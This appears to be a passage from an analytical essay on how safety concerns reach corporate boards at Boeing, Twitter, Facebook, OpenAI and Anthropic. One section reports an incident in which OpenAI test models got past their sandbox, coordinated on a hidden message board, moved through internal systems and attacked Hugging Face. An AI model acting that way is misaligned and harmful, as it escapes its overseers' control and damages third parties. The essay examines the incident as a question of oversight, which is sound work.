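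That wording may mean only that he gives the committee regular presentations. A finance chief does the same for the audit committee but works for the chief executive. The FAA's February 2024 *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* lists the new officer as reporting to the chief engineer and places his office inside the engineering function. The safety chief therefore gained rank, but it isn't clear whether he kept the formal reporting line to the committee that Pasztor had received in 2019.

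Delaney's seat on the Executive Council probably helped. It gave him direct access to the people who ran Boeing's businesses, and a standing that SVB's internal auditors had lacked. According to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2023* (2023), the company was by then discussing safety issues every week with the heads of those businesses, the chief engineer and FAA staff.

### What employees told the expert panel

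Congress ordered an outside review in a 2020 law that followed the crashes. The panel, whose members included specialists from NASA and the FAA, started work in March 2023. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys by the company and its unions, and conducted over 250 interviews, some with FAA staff. The review covered only Boeing's commercial aircraft business.

Boeing arranged the employee interviews, and some employees said company lawyers had briefed them beforehand. If this had any effect, it probably made people more guarded. The panel interviewed only one director, so its report is much better evidence of what employees experienced than of what the board heard.

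The panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference with the employees who do certification work for the FAA. In 2021 the company had separated their organisation from the design engineers and the business units. But some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones, despite the change "on paper". The written procedures still described the old structure.

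Fear of retaliation also persisted after the reorganisation. A manager who decided on someone's pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate a safety report from within the same chain of command, which made some employees hesitate to report anything. Certification staff could still face retaliation in decisions about salary and furloughs. Some said their leaders had begun to treat them differently or had given them assignments they hadn't asked for. Whereas WorldCom employees avoided the auditors because of the auditors' boss, Boeing employees seem to have worried more about their own bosses, so changing the safety chief's reporting line wouldn't have removed that worry.

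Many employees also didn't understand Boeing's safety management system, the procedures the company was meant to use to find and control hazards. The documents were complicated and kept changing. When Boeing revised the main manual between 2022 and 2023, its only explanation was "Major Rewrite". Employees were unsure which reporting channel to use. They doubted that Speak Up, an online portal launched in 2019, would keep their names secret, and generally preferred to tell their manager.

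Telling a manager about a problem is often sensible, since the manager may be able to fix it the same day. But managers didn't consistently enter the reports they received into the safety management system, and the FAA panel couldn't verify that anyone tracked or resolved them systematically. A board that relies on its safety chief may therefore not learn of a widespread problem. Suppose ten mechanics in different buildings each tell a manager about the same badly fitting part, and each manager deals with it locally. The safety chief never sees the pattern and can truthfully tell the directors in a private session that none has come up.

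The panel also could not tell whether the changes for certification staff had worked. It asked Boeing for measurements and received none, and a director who asked would presumably have received none either. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. The true weight may have been somewhat higher, because the board safety committee also advised on each executive's safety performance.

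Interviewees also told the panel that whether senior executives listened to pilots depended on who held the top jobs, and that the chief pilot had less authority than the chief engineer. A safety chief within engineering may be poorly placed to correct that, because pilots and engineers can disagree about what a crew will be able to do in an emergency.

The panel made 53 recommendations, including a more autonomous process for investigating reports and more authority for the top pilot. None would have moved the safety chief out of engineering or changed how he reported to the board. The panel may have thought that reporting line was adequate, but it mainly asked about what happened lower in the company. I think the findings are best read as evidence that two good reporting lines at the top can't make up for bad ones below. They provide little evidence about whether the lines at the top were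 good.

### After the door plug

The panel was still at work on 5 January 2024, when a door plug, which fills an unused exit, came off a 737 MAX 9 in mid-flight, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024). The panel had no mandate to investigate particular accidents, but it wrote that serious quality problems that became public during its review had increased its concern that Boeing's safety messages weren't being put into practice across the company.

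The accident alone is weak evidence against Boeing's reporting lines. To judge them, we would need to know whether anyone had noticed a relevant problem beforehand, and whether the safety chief or the directors had heard about it. But the accident does mean we can't treat the 2019 and 2021 reforms as a proven success.

Boeing then urged employees to raise concerns. It says they sent more than six times as many reports through its Speak Up channel in the first two months of 2024 as in the same period of 2023, and it considers this a sign of progress. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) gives a further 220 percent increase in the number of reports per year.

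More reporting is probably good news, because people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. But reporting would likely rise after a frightening accident and a company-wide appeal even if employees did not trust the portal. If many of the concerns were old, the safety chief and the directors had been working with far too little information. The share of employees willing to give their names would better measure trust, and the share of reports that led to a repair or a changed procedure would better measure whether the portal works.

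Boeing, its machinists' union and the FAA have also set up a joint committee to review reports in Washington state, where the company has its largest factories. That should help with the problem of managers investigating their own staff, at least in that state. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations and committed to tracking each one to completion (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

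### Private sessions with the safety chief

By 2025 Don Ruhmann was Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer. Under the charter that Boeing had online in June 2026, the board's safety committee meets in executive session "as it deems necessary or appropriate", and it may invite any member of management, including the chief executive, the chief engineer and the safety chief. The meeting rules in place in May 2025 were the same.

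These rules allow the directors to see Ruhmann alone but don't require it, and they aren't evidence that such a session has ever taken place. They also don't establish whether he still works for the chief engineer. If he does, private sessions would be especially useful to him, since the executive he might most need to criticise could otherwise be in the room. But unlike the audit committee's meetings with the internal auditors, a session with Ruhmann happens only if someone decides it is needed, and he may have to ask for it himself.

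## Twitter's security chief and Facebook's privacy officers

Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security from November 2020 to January 2022, sat on the company's senior executive team and reported directly to the chief executive. He says that executives controlled what he could tell the directors, and that the chief executive dismissed him while he was trying to correct a misleading report to the board. At Facebook, only a committee of independent directors can dismiss the officers who run the privacy programme, under an order that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can enforce.

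Zatko has made far more evidence public than Twitter has. His lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2022), a nonprofit, set out his account in a disclosure to federal agencies that July. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Data Security at Risk* (2022) page includes the disclosure, along with more than 40 exhibits. But the lawyers were arguing for Zatko's side, and no court seems to have decided whether their account of the board meetings is true.

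### Zatko's first year

Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, hired Zatko after teenage hackers took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and other well-known users, according to WHYY's *A former employee accuses Twitter of big security lapses in a whistleblower complaint*. Zatko's job covered information security, privacy, physical security, information technology and the enforcement of content rules. Like SVB's chief risk officer, he had to report on problems he was also supposed to fix.

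By about February 2021 he had prepared detailed papers for the board on the company's security problems. According to the disclosure, he was then told not to send them. CNN's report on the disclosure adds that executives told him to brief the directors orally instead.

There can be ordinary reasons to brief directors orally instead of in writing. They may already have too much to read, as Wells Fargo's did, and a written list of weaknesses can turn up later in a lawsuit. But directors can't reread a talk, show it to an outside expert or compare it with next quarter's figures, so they would have found it hard to tell whether anything was improving.

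The directors did hear some bad news. At a board risk committee meeting around the third quarter of 2021, a director asked why Twitter hadn't made more progress against automated accounts and harmful content. Zatko remembers an executive admitting that the company had "intentionally and knowingly deprioritized" the problem to focus on user growth. If he remembers correctly, the director got a frank answer, but had to know enough to ask the question.

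### The December papers

Parag Agrawal succeeded Dorsey on 29 November 2021. According to The Independent's *What are the Twitter whistleblower’s allegations against company?*, he had been Twitter's chief technology officer for more than four years and had previously overseen security. Zatko was therefore working for someone who had been responsible for some of the weaknesses he wanted to describe.

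Zatko wrote to Agrawal that his presentation for his first board meeting as chief executive contained "numerous and some significant, misrepresentations". More seriously, Zatko's disclosure alleges that on 14 December Agrawal told him, against his advice, to give the risk committee documents that both men knew were false and misleading. If so, the directors received the documents from their head of security and presumably took them as his own view.

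For example, The Washington Post, which published the disclosure at the same time as CNN, reported that the directors learned that 92 percent of employees' computers had security software installed, but not that the software had found about a third of the machines to be insecure. Both figures could be accurate. If Twitter had 10,000 computers, a director who saw only the first figure would think that 800 needed attention, when the number would be closer to 4,000.

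### Correcting the record

Zatko later wrote a report to the board about these papers. In a passage reproduced in *Twitter Whistleblower Revelations Excerpts*, he says he offered to create replacement slides and Agrawal told him not to. He also wrote to Agrawal in an email that the committee's documents had been "at worst fraudulent".

In January 2022 Zatko began collecting evidence, and Twitter's chief compliance officer opened a fraud investigation. The disclosure alleges that on 18 January Agrawal lied about Zatko's efforts to fix the December papers, and that when Zatko tried to respond, a director interrupted and refused to let him speak. Agrawal fired Zatko the next day.

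Within hours, the compliance officer emailed Zatko's personal address to ask for his corrections. At least five such emails had arrived by 27 January. Zatko says he spent at least 150 unpaid hours on the report, without his laptop or his Twitter accounts. His lawyers argue that the emails show the compliance staff understood how serious the matter was, but the staff may have been following their standard procedure for fraud allegations. Either way, Twitter had a process for investigating his complaint but removed him from his job before he had finished making it.

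### Twitter's reply

Twitter said it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and called his complaint "opportunistic" and "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies". Agrawal defended the company in an email to employees on 23 August 2022 and wrote that Zatko had been accountable for much of the work he was now criticising (Bloomberg Law, *Read Twitter CEO Agrawal’s Memo About the Whistle-Blower*, 2022).

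In September Zatko told a Senate hearing that Twitter's leaders were misleading "even its own board of directors" (GPB, 2022). Twitter repeated its denial afterwards, but according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it didn't specify which allegations were wrong.

Both sides could be partly right, since Zatko may have been a poor manager and still have been right about the slide. He had been in charge of security for 13 months when the committee received the papers, so a franker version would have embarrassed him as well as Agrawal, which makes his objection somewhat more credible. But an executive who expects to lose his job has a reason to put objections in writing. The Stack notes that Twitter's chief information security officer left in the same week. That could mean she shared his concerns, or only that a new chief executive wanted a new team.

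The complaint's timing also invited suspicion because it became public while Elon Musk was trying to get out of an agreement to buy Twitter. Zatko's lawyers say he began preparing it in early March, before Musk had expressed any interest in the company.

Carpenter (2022), in *Why Twitter executives shouldn’t sweat a whistleblower’s Senate testimony too much*, objected that many of Zatko's claims rested on secondhand knowledge and that there was no public proof that Twitter had meant to mislead regulators. This objection is weaker against his claims about the board, because he says he received the instructions and wrote the emails himself. It is harder to judge whether the December papers were as misleading as he says, because the directors, whom Musk removed when he bought Twitter in October 2022, have not given a detailed public account of what they understood at the time.

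### The Facebook order

In 2012 the FTC ordered Facebook to stop misrepresenting how it protected users' information and to run a privacy programme. In 2019 the agency alleged that Facebook had broken that order, partly by misleading users about how much they could control their data and partly by failing to maintain an adequate programme. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new terms, which the government filed in court on 24 July 2019 as the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019). The agency could change its own order only after the court approved those terms in April 2020 (FTC, 2020).

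The new terms created a privacy committee of the board, made up of independent directors chosen by an independent nominating committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes and could otherwise have removed a director who annoyed him. Removing a member over good-faith work on the committee takes two-thirds of the voting shares, "more than the votes Mark Zuckerberg controls" (FTC, 2019). The agency's press release describes this as a supermajority of the board, but its fact sheet also refers to voting shares.

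The compliance officers run the privacy programme. Under the order, as the FTC summarises it, the committee must approve them and they "can be removed only by that committee". The Federal Reserve's rule for bank risk officers has no such clause. The FTC's summaries don't mention the officers' pay, so executives may still influence them through it. The protection also covers only the privacy officers, not whoever leads AI safety at Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called.

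Every quarter, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must "independently submit" certifications to the FTC that the company is complying with the order. Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) also mentions an annual certification. Anyone who certifies falsely risks civil and criminal penalties. Signing separately gives the officers some leverage, because an officer who thinks the programme has a serious gap can refuse to sign, and Zuckerberg would then have to explain the missing certificate to the FTC.

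An outside assessor checks the programme. According to the FTC's fact sheet, the committee must meet the assessor every quarter, "without management present", to hear about any new or continuing material privacy risk. The committee can remove the assessor only if the FTC agrees. The quarterly meetings resemble the private sessions that audit committees hold with auditors, except that a regulator can enforce them.

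The FTC's summaries don't mention a private meeting between the committee and the compliance officers. The officers are protected from dismissal, while the assessor, who has no part in running the programme, meets the committee privately. This keeps the independent check separate from the officers' opinions. The committee should still meet the officers alone too, because they may know that a team plans to launch something risky next month.

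Two of the five FTC commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the settlement because they thought it was too weak. Chopra objected that it excused Facebook's officers and directors for failing to make the company comply with the 2012 order, as they were legally required to do.

### Facebook's terms applied to Twitter

Twitter was also under an FTC order, which dated from 2011 and required a "comprehensive information security program". Zatko told the Senate that the company had never built the systems to comply with the order. Like Facebook's 2012 order, Twitter's left management in control of what the directors heard about the programme.

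Under terms like Facebook's, Agrawal couldn't have dismissed Zatko on his own in January 2022. The directors might have agreed that Zatko was performing badly, but they would have had to decide whether to dismiss him themselves, while a fraud investigation based on his complaint was open. They would also have had a strong reason to ask for his side first. An assessor who didn't work for Agrawal could have told them in private about the insecure computers.

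The terms would have helped less in December, because protecting an officer from dismissal doesn't stop a chief executive from changing the officer's slides. Zatko could have refused to supply the papers with less risk to his job, but he would still have needed a way to send the directors his own version. The directors would also have had to be willing to listen, and if one of them really did cut him off in January, a rule about dismissal wouldn't have prevented it.

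### How the order has worked

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had violated the 2020 order. The assessor had already reported "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme, according to Appel (2023). The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* also accuses the company of misleading users in two ways. Facebook had promised to stop sharing people's data with apps they hadn't used for 90 days, but in some cases kept doing so until June 2020. It had also promised that children using its Messenger Kids app could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors let some of them join group chats and video calls with unapproved contacts.

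These two allegations are poor evidence about the privacy committee. Facebook fixed the last of the Messenger Kids errors in July 2019, before the FTC announced the settlement, and most of the data sharing took place before the court approved it.

The assessor's findings are more informative, though they can support opposite conclusions. They suggest that the assessor was willing to criticise the company and that the criticism reached the regulator, but also that the programme still had serious problems after the committee, the officers and the certifications were in place. Since the directors had to meet the assessor every quarter, they had probably heard about the gaps before the FTC made its allegations. The directors' response isn't public, so it's hard to say whether the committee failed or was partway through a long effort to fix the programme.

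The FTC proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also wanted at least one member of the privacy committee to have recent experience at a nonprofit working on privacy, consumer protection or civil liberties. Its most drastic proposal would have stopped Meta from releasing new products or features until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. Critics objected that this would put the assessor in charge of every launch. The assessor could also have ended up reviewing its own work, since any gap found after a launch would cast doubt on its earlier confirmation.

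Meta called the proposal a political stunt and said it had spent vast resources on its privacy programme. It also went to court to argue that the FTC couldn't rewrite the settlement on its own. *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), an FTC case page last updated on 10 January 2025, lists a decision by the agency on its authority to modify the order. The FTC was therefore still dealing with whether it could change the terms more than a year and a half after making the allegations.

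## OpenAI: how safety concerns reached the board, 2023 to 2026

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Like Zatko at Twitter, they complained that a chief executive had distorted what the board heard. Within a week Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

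Some of the evidence is sworn testimony from people on both sides, given in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the company's charitable mission. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI after a three-week trial, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about the mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the directors about safety.

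### What the directors knew in 2023

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Its directors were supposed to put the mission, that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, ahead of profit. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified in a video deposition that she thought the structure could resist investor pressure, but only if executives kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). By 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

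Helen Toner, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave more detail, though not under oath, in The TED AI Show's interview *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She also said Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it almost impossible for them to judge how well those processes worked. According to Toner, he had an innocent explanation each time, but after years of this the four directors who dismissed him no longer believed what he told them.

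The claim about safety processes is more serious than the ChatGPT example, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview and few people there seem to have expected its success. Toner described Altman as the board's "main conduit" to the company, so when the directors stopped trusting him, they had no other regular source to check his account against.

One dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which was not part of the board of directors, reviewed models before release. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. McCauley also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, said that if this was true, no board could accept it, even if the model proved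 safe.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes Rosie Campbell, a former employee, on why such reviews should be taken seriously. She said that one model had not been a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

Finding out whether the reviewers had examined GPT-4 Turbo shouldn't have required any technical judgment. A director who could talk to them alone could probably have settled it in one conversation.

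### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. In an October 2025 deposition, he testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but hadn't thought it feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. In 2023, after several directors had left, he took his concerns to McCauley, Toner and Adam D'Angelo, the three independent directors.

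They asked him for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo alleging that Altman lied to his executives and set them against one another, and sent it to those three in a disappearing email. He worried about leaks and thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

Even though Sutskever had a vote on the board, he felt he needed a secret channel to other directors. Altman and Brockman were also directors, so at an ordinary board meeting he would have had to make his case in front of them. He testified that he had not had frequent contact with Toner or McCauley earlier that year. Routine private sessions would have given him a chance to raise smaller concerns sooner. Toner says that in October 2023 two executives told the directors about experiences they hadn't felt comfortable sharing before.

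But speaking privately didn't make the information reliable. Most of Sutskever's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo's account of GPT-4 Turbo relied on what she had told Sutskever about the views of Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, and he didn't check with Kwon. In 2025 Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He still considered secondhand knowledge useful as a reason to investigate further. His memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he didn't know whether they had interviewed them.

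OpenAI's directors were relying on executives who were themselves in conflict with Altman. At WorldCom, by contrast, Bobbitt could ask KPMG to check Cooper's findings, and he had the firm's opinion within days. An independent team that could pull the review records would have helped OpenAI's directors more than more screenshots would.

Secrecy also hurt the directors afterward. Toner says they told almost nobody except their lawyers beforehand, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. So employees learned of the dispute only after it was over, and McCauley testified that she heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling staff to describe "an evil coup". Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

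### The law firm's finding

After Altman's return, a committee of new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024 but published only a summary. WilmerHale found that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board, and that the board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

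Bret Taylor, the current board chair, cited this finding in his reply to Toner's interview and added that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt that the two directors who oversaw the inquiry were independent. Altman defended his honesty when he testified in May 2026, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

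The finding is easier to reconcile with Toner's account than either side tends to suggest. Her claim is not that a particular product was dangerous but that the directors couldn't rely on what Altman told them, including about the processes for checking whether a product was dangerous. A board in that position would have trouble knowing whether it had a safety problem. The firm's summary covers why the directors acted, but not whether what Altman told them about safety was accurate.

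### A security memo sent to directors

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team that worked on controlling very capable future systems, also went to the directors. In a podcast interview in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, he said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most valuable secrets. By his account, he first shared it with colleagues and some executives, and then, after a serious security incident, with a couple of directors.

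Aschenbrenner says the directors pressed management about security, management was unhappy that he had gone to them, and HR gave him a formal warning. He says the company later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to the dismissal. The stated reason was a leak, which Aschenbrenner describes as sharing a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment.

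The warning to Aschenbrenner may matter more than the disputed reason for his dismissal. If he describes it correctly, any colleague who heard about it would have concluded that writing to a director counted as misconduct. Executives can reasonably discourage employees from sending directors every disagreement, because part-time directors can't investigate them all. A safety head with a duty to report to the board would have given him someone to take the memo to, and would have been much harder to reprimand for passing it on.

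### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September, after a 90-day review, the board made the committee independent, without Altman on it. Peters reported in The Verge that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chaired it and that the other members were D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and lawyer Nicole Seligman. The committee could delay a model's launch over safety concerns, and company leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models.

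The committee's members were therefore more independent than the information they received. Kolter could at least judge a technical evaluation himself, which few directors at Wells Fargo or Boeing could have done. But even an expert can misjudge a model if the briefing leaves out a test.

Kolter's testimony in the Musk case is the best evidence that the committee does more than listen. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the transcript. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back.

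Wells Fargo's directors wished they had asked for more data, so it is encouraging that OpenAI's committee did. But OpenAI hasn't published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. If executives had already told the committee that a test was incomplete, a delay would mainly suggest that they were candid, whereas if the committee discovered this itself, the delay would suggest that directors could find problems their briefing had left out.

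### The agreements of October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept control of it and appoints its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California each obtained commitments in return for not objecting to the change. The main sources are a Delaware Department of Justice press release, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

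This left the committee with strong formal powers. It remains part of the nonprofit and can require safeguards or halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A separate contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. When the company's directors decide such matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

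Kolter's rights to information are weaker. He sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He is entitled to everything the company's directors regularly receive and any other information they receive about safety. But if executives tell none of those directors about a failed test, this clause gives him no right to hear about it. The complaint in 2023 was about what executives told the board as a whole.

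The clause on staff may be more useful. It requires the company to give the nonprofit access to employees when the nonprofit reasonably needs it for the mission, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. The committee could presumably use this clause to question safety staff alone. But it would have to ask for the meeting, and regular sessions are meant to avoid the awkwardness of asking.

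The California memorandum doesn't require private sessions with anyone who works on safety, and Delaware's summary doesn't mention them either. The memorandum also gives the committee no say in who leads safety, what that person earns or who can dismiss them. It mentions the chief compliance officer only as someone who will help train the directors in their legal duties. The FTC's order for Facebook is stricter about private meetings and dismissals.

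The attorneys general have direct access to OpenAI. Members of the nonprofit's strategy committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available four times a year. The memorandum doesn't provide for meetings with the safety committee, but it requires advance notice of any material change to that committee's authority.

Part-time directors also need staff to read material for them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The agreement lets the committee borrow employees from the company, but these employees later return to the managers whose work they were checking.

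When the coalition wrote in September 2026, Kolter was still the only director who served solely on the nonprofit's board. The agreements require a second such director by late October. OpenAI had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but it put them on both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

### Reporting lines below the committee

OpenAI last revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results, assesses whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board's safety committee can review that decision and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse the decision.

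The group thus formally advises management, and the committee also directs its questions to management. Suppose the group recommends another month of testing and Altman decides to release the model now. The directors can overrule him if they hear about the disagreement, but they would normally ask Altman himself. The IIA's Standards require a chief audit executive to report a comparable dispute to the board.

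Even this structure has limited legal backing. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with a California AI safety law and a European code of practice, and it could face penalties in California for violating it. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework leaves out the provisions that give the Safety Advisory Group its responsibilities. The older framework doesn't reflect the restructuring or the committee's agreed power to require safeguards.

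OpenAI's safety head is also hard to identify. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety, according to Lopatto and Field's report from the trial for The Verge. These staff belong to several teams, including one for guardrails and evaluations, one for the Preparedness Framework, and one that trains models to follow human values. Each team leader would know different things, so a committee that met privately with only one could miss a great deal.

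These teams also change often. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved two groups working on long-term risks, although Kolter said other teams had taken over some of their research. TechCrunch names Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic in February 2026, as head of preparedness. Six months later OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The head of safety systems, who ran the work on guardrails, had announced in July that he was leaving.

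Nothing public suggests that he left over a safety dispute. But a departing officer has less to fear from the chief executive than one who hopes for promotion, so the committee would have had good reason to see him alone before he left. A reporting line also belongs to a post, so if OpenAI did dissolve the preparedness team, the committee would lose any regular contact it had with the team's leader and have to start again with someone else.

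### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were not supposed to have internet access. They got around this restriction, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

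OpenAI had several earlier chances to see the danger. According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May. A team noticed this that month but didn't understand its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

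On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack, which lasted a weekend. OpenAI didn't realise its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

On-call staff made the decision on 27 June, and there is no sign that an executive hid the alert from the directors. If staff dealt with the alert locally, as managers at Boeing sometimes did with safety reports, the safety head may not have known about it either. A private board session the following week would have helped only if the alert had reached the safety head. OpenAI needed a rule listing the events that staff had to report upward, and agents using an unauthorised channel to move through the company's network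 would belong near the top of that list.

The first public evidence of the committee's role is OpenAI's (2026) announcement on 21 July that it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the message board, the alert or the crashed server before the attack, or who first told it about the attack and on what day. If the committee did hear of the earlier warnings, it would have been overseeing a review that included its own response to them.

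The outside reviewers couldn't fill this gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to analyse only what happened between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Many of the key events fell in that week, and the narrow scope probably helped the groups finish by late August. But the three earlier warnings came just before that period, so OpenAI's own report is the main account of how its staff handled them. The independent analysis concentrates on how the agents behaved.

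The attack also exposed a limit in the committee's best-known power, which is to halt a release. That power does nothing about a model that nobody plans to release, and this one did its damage during internal testing. The committee's authority also covers the company's safety practices during development, and it can require safeguards. But to use that authority, the directors have to know what is happening inside the company between launches, when no release review informs them.

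### Pausing training and rating Astra

The same arrangements were tested in August with OpenAI's next large model, GPT-6 Astra. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should stop developing a model once it judges that the model has reached the "Critical" level in a field such as cyberattacks. OpenAI had also said it would add the safeguards for such a model to the framework before any model reached that level.

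As Astra approached the threshold, the company paused some of its training and testing. On 18 August it announced that it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. By the time Not For Private Gain published its report in September, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks and was preparing to release it, but had not yet updated the framework.

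The coalition credits OpenAI for slowing down but objects that it was improvising safeguards the framework should already have contained. The objection is persuasive when applied to the directors' role, because even a committee of part-time members can check a decision against a written standard fairly quickly. Without a written standard, the committee has to judge whether the new safeguards are good enough, and it depends far more on the people who designed them.

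Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have assessed Astra's rating, and Altman or his delegate should have made the final decision. The committee's role in restarting the training run depends on the contract that gives it the right to approve "safety and security" actions. Ending a pause that began for safety reasons seems to qualify. But OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of that phrase, so outsiders can't tell whether the company needed the committee's approval on 28 August or only had to inform it.

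OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, and the first is due around the end of October 2026. The agreement doesn't require the report to cover the committee's work. The coalition has asked OpenAI to include when and how the committee learned of safety incidents and what it did about them. A list of the dates when the committee learned of the message board, the June alert, the attack and Astra's rating would reveal little of commercial value, and outsiders could compare it with when OpenAI's staff learned of each.

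## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and other developers' safety heads

OpenAI divides its safety work among several teams, and their leaders change often. Anthropic has one named officer in charge of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the commitment to appoint this Responsible Scaling Officer to the first version of the policy, from September 2023. The officer has a lot of power over which models the company builds and releases. The policy is much less clear about how the officer deals with the board.

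### The officer's duties

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists six duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments, and checks whether major contracts fit the policy. The officer also oversees how the company carries out the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, proposes changes to it, and receives reports of possible violations.

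An internal auditor could do the last of these. Most of the others are management decisions, which the IIA tells auditors to stay out of.

Suppose an employee thinks Anthropic released a model without a safeguard that its Responsible Scaling Policy required. The officer who receives the complaint may have approved the release, and may also have decided that the policy didn't require the safeguard. The officer could then propose rewording the policy to match that interpretation. Even if the officer acted in good faith, the employee would have good reason to want someone else to review the complaint.

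Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. His other job presumably includes making the models more capable, so he isn't a safety head in the sense of someone whose main job is safety. At the time, Anthropic was also recruiting a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work, which sounds closer to that kind of job.

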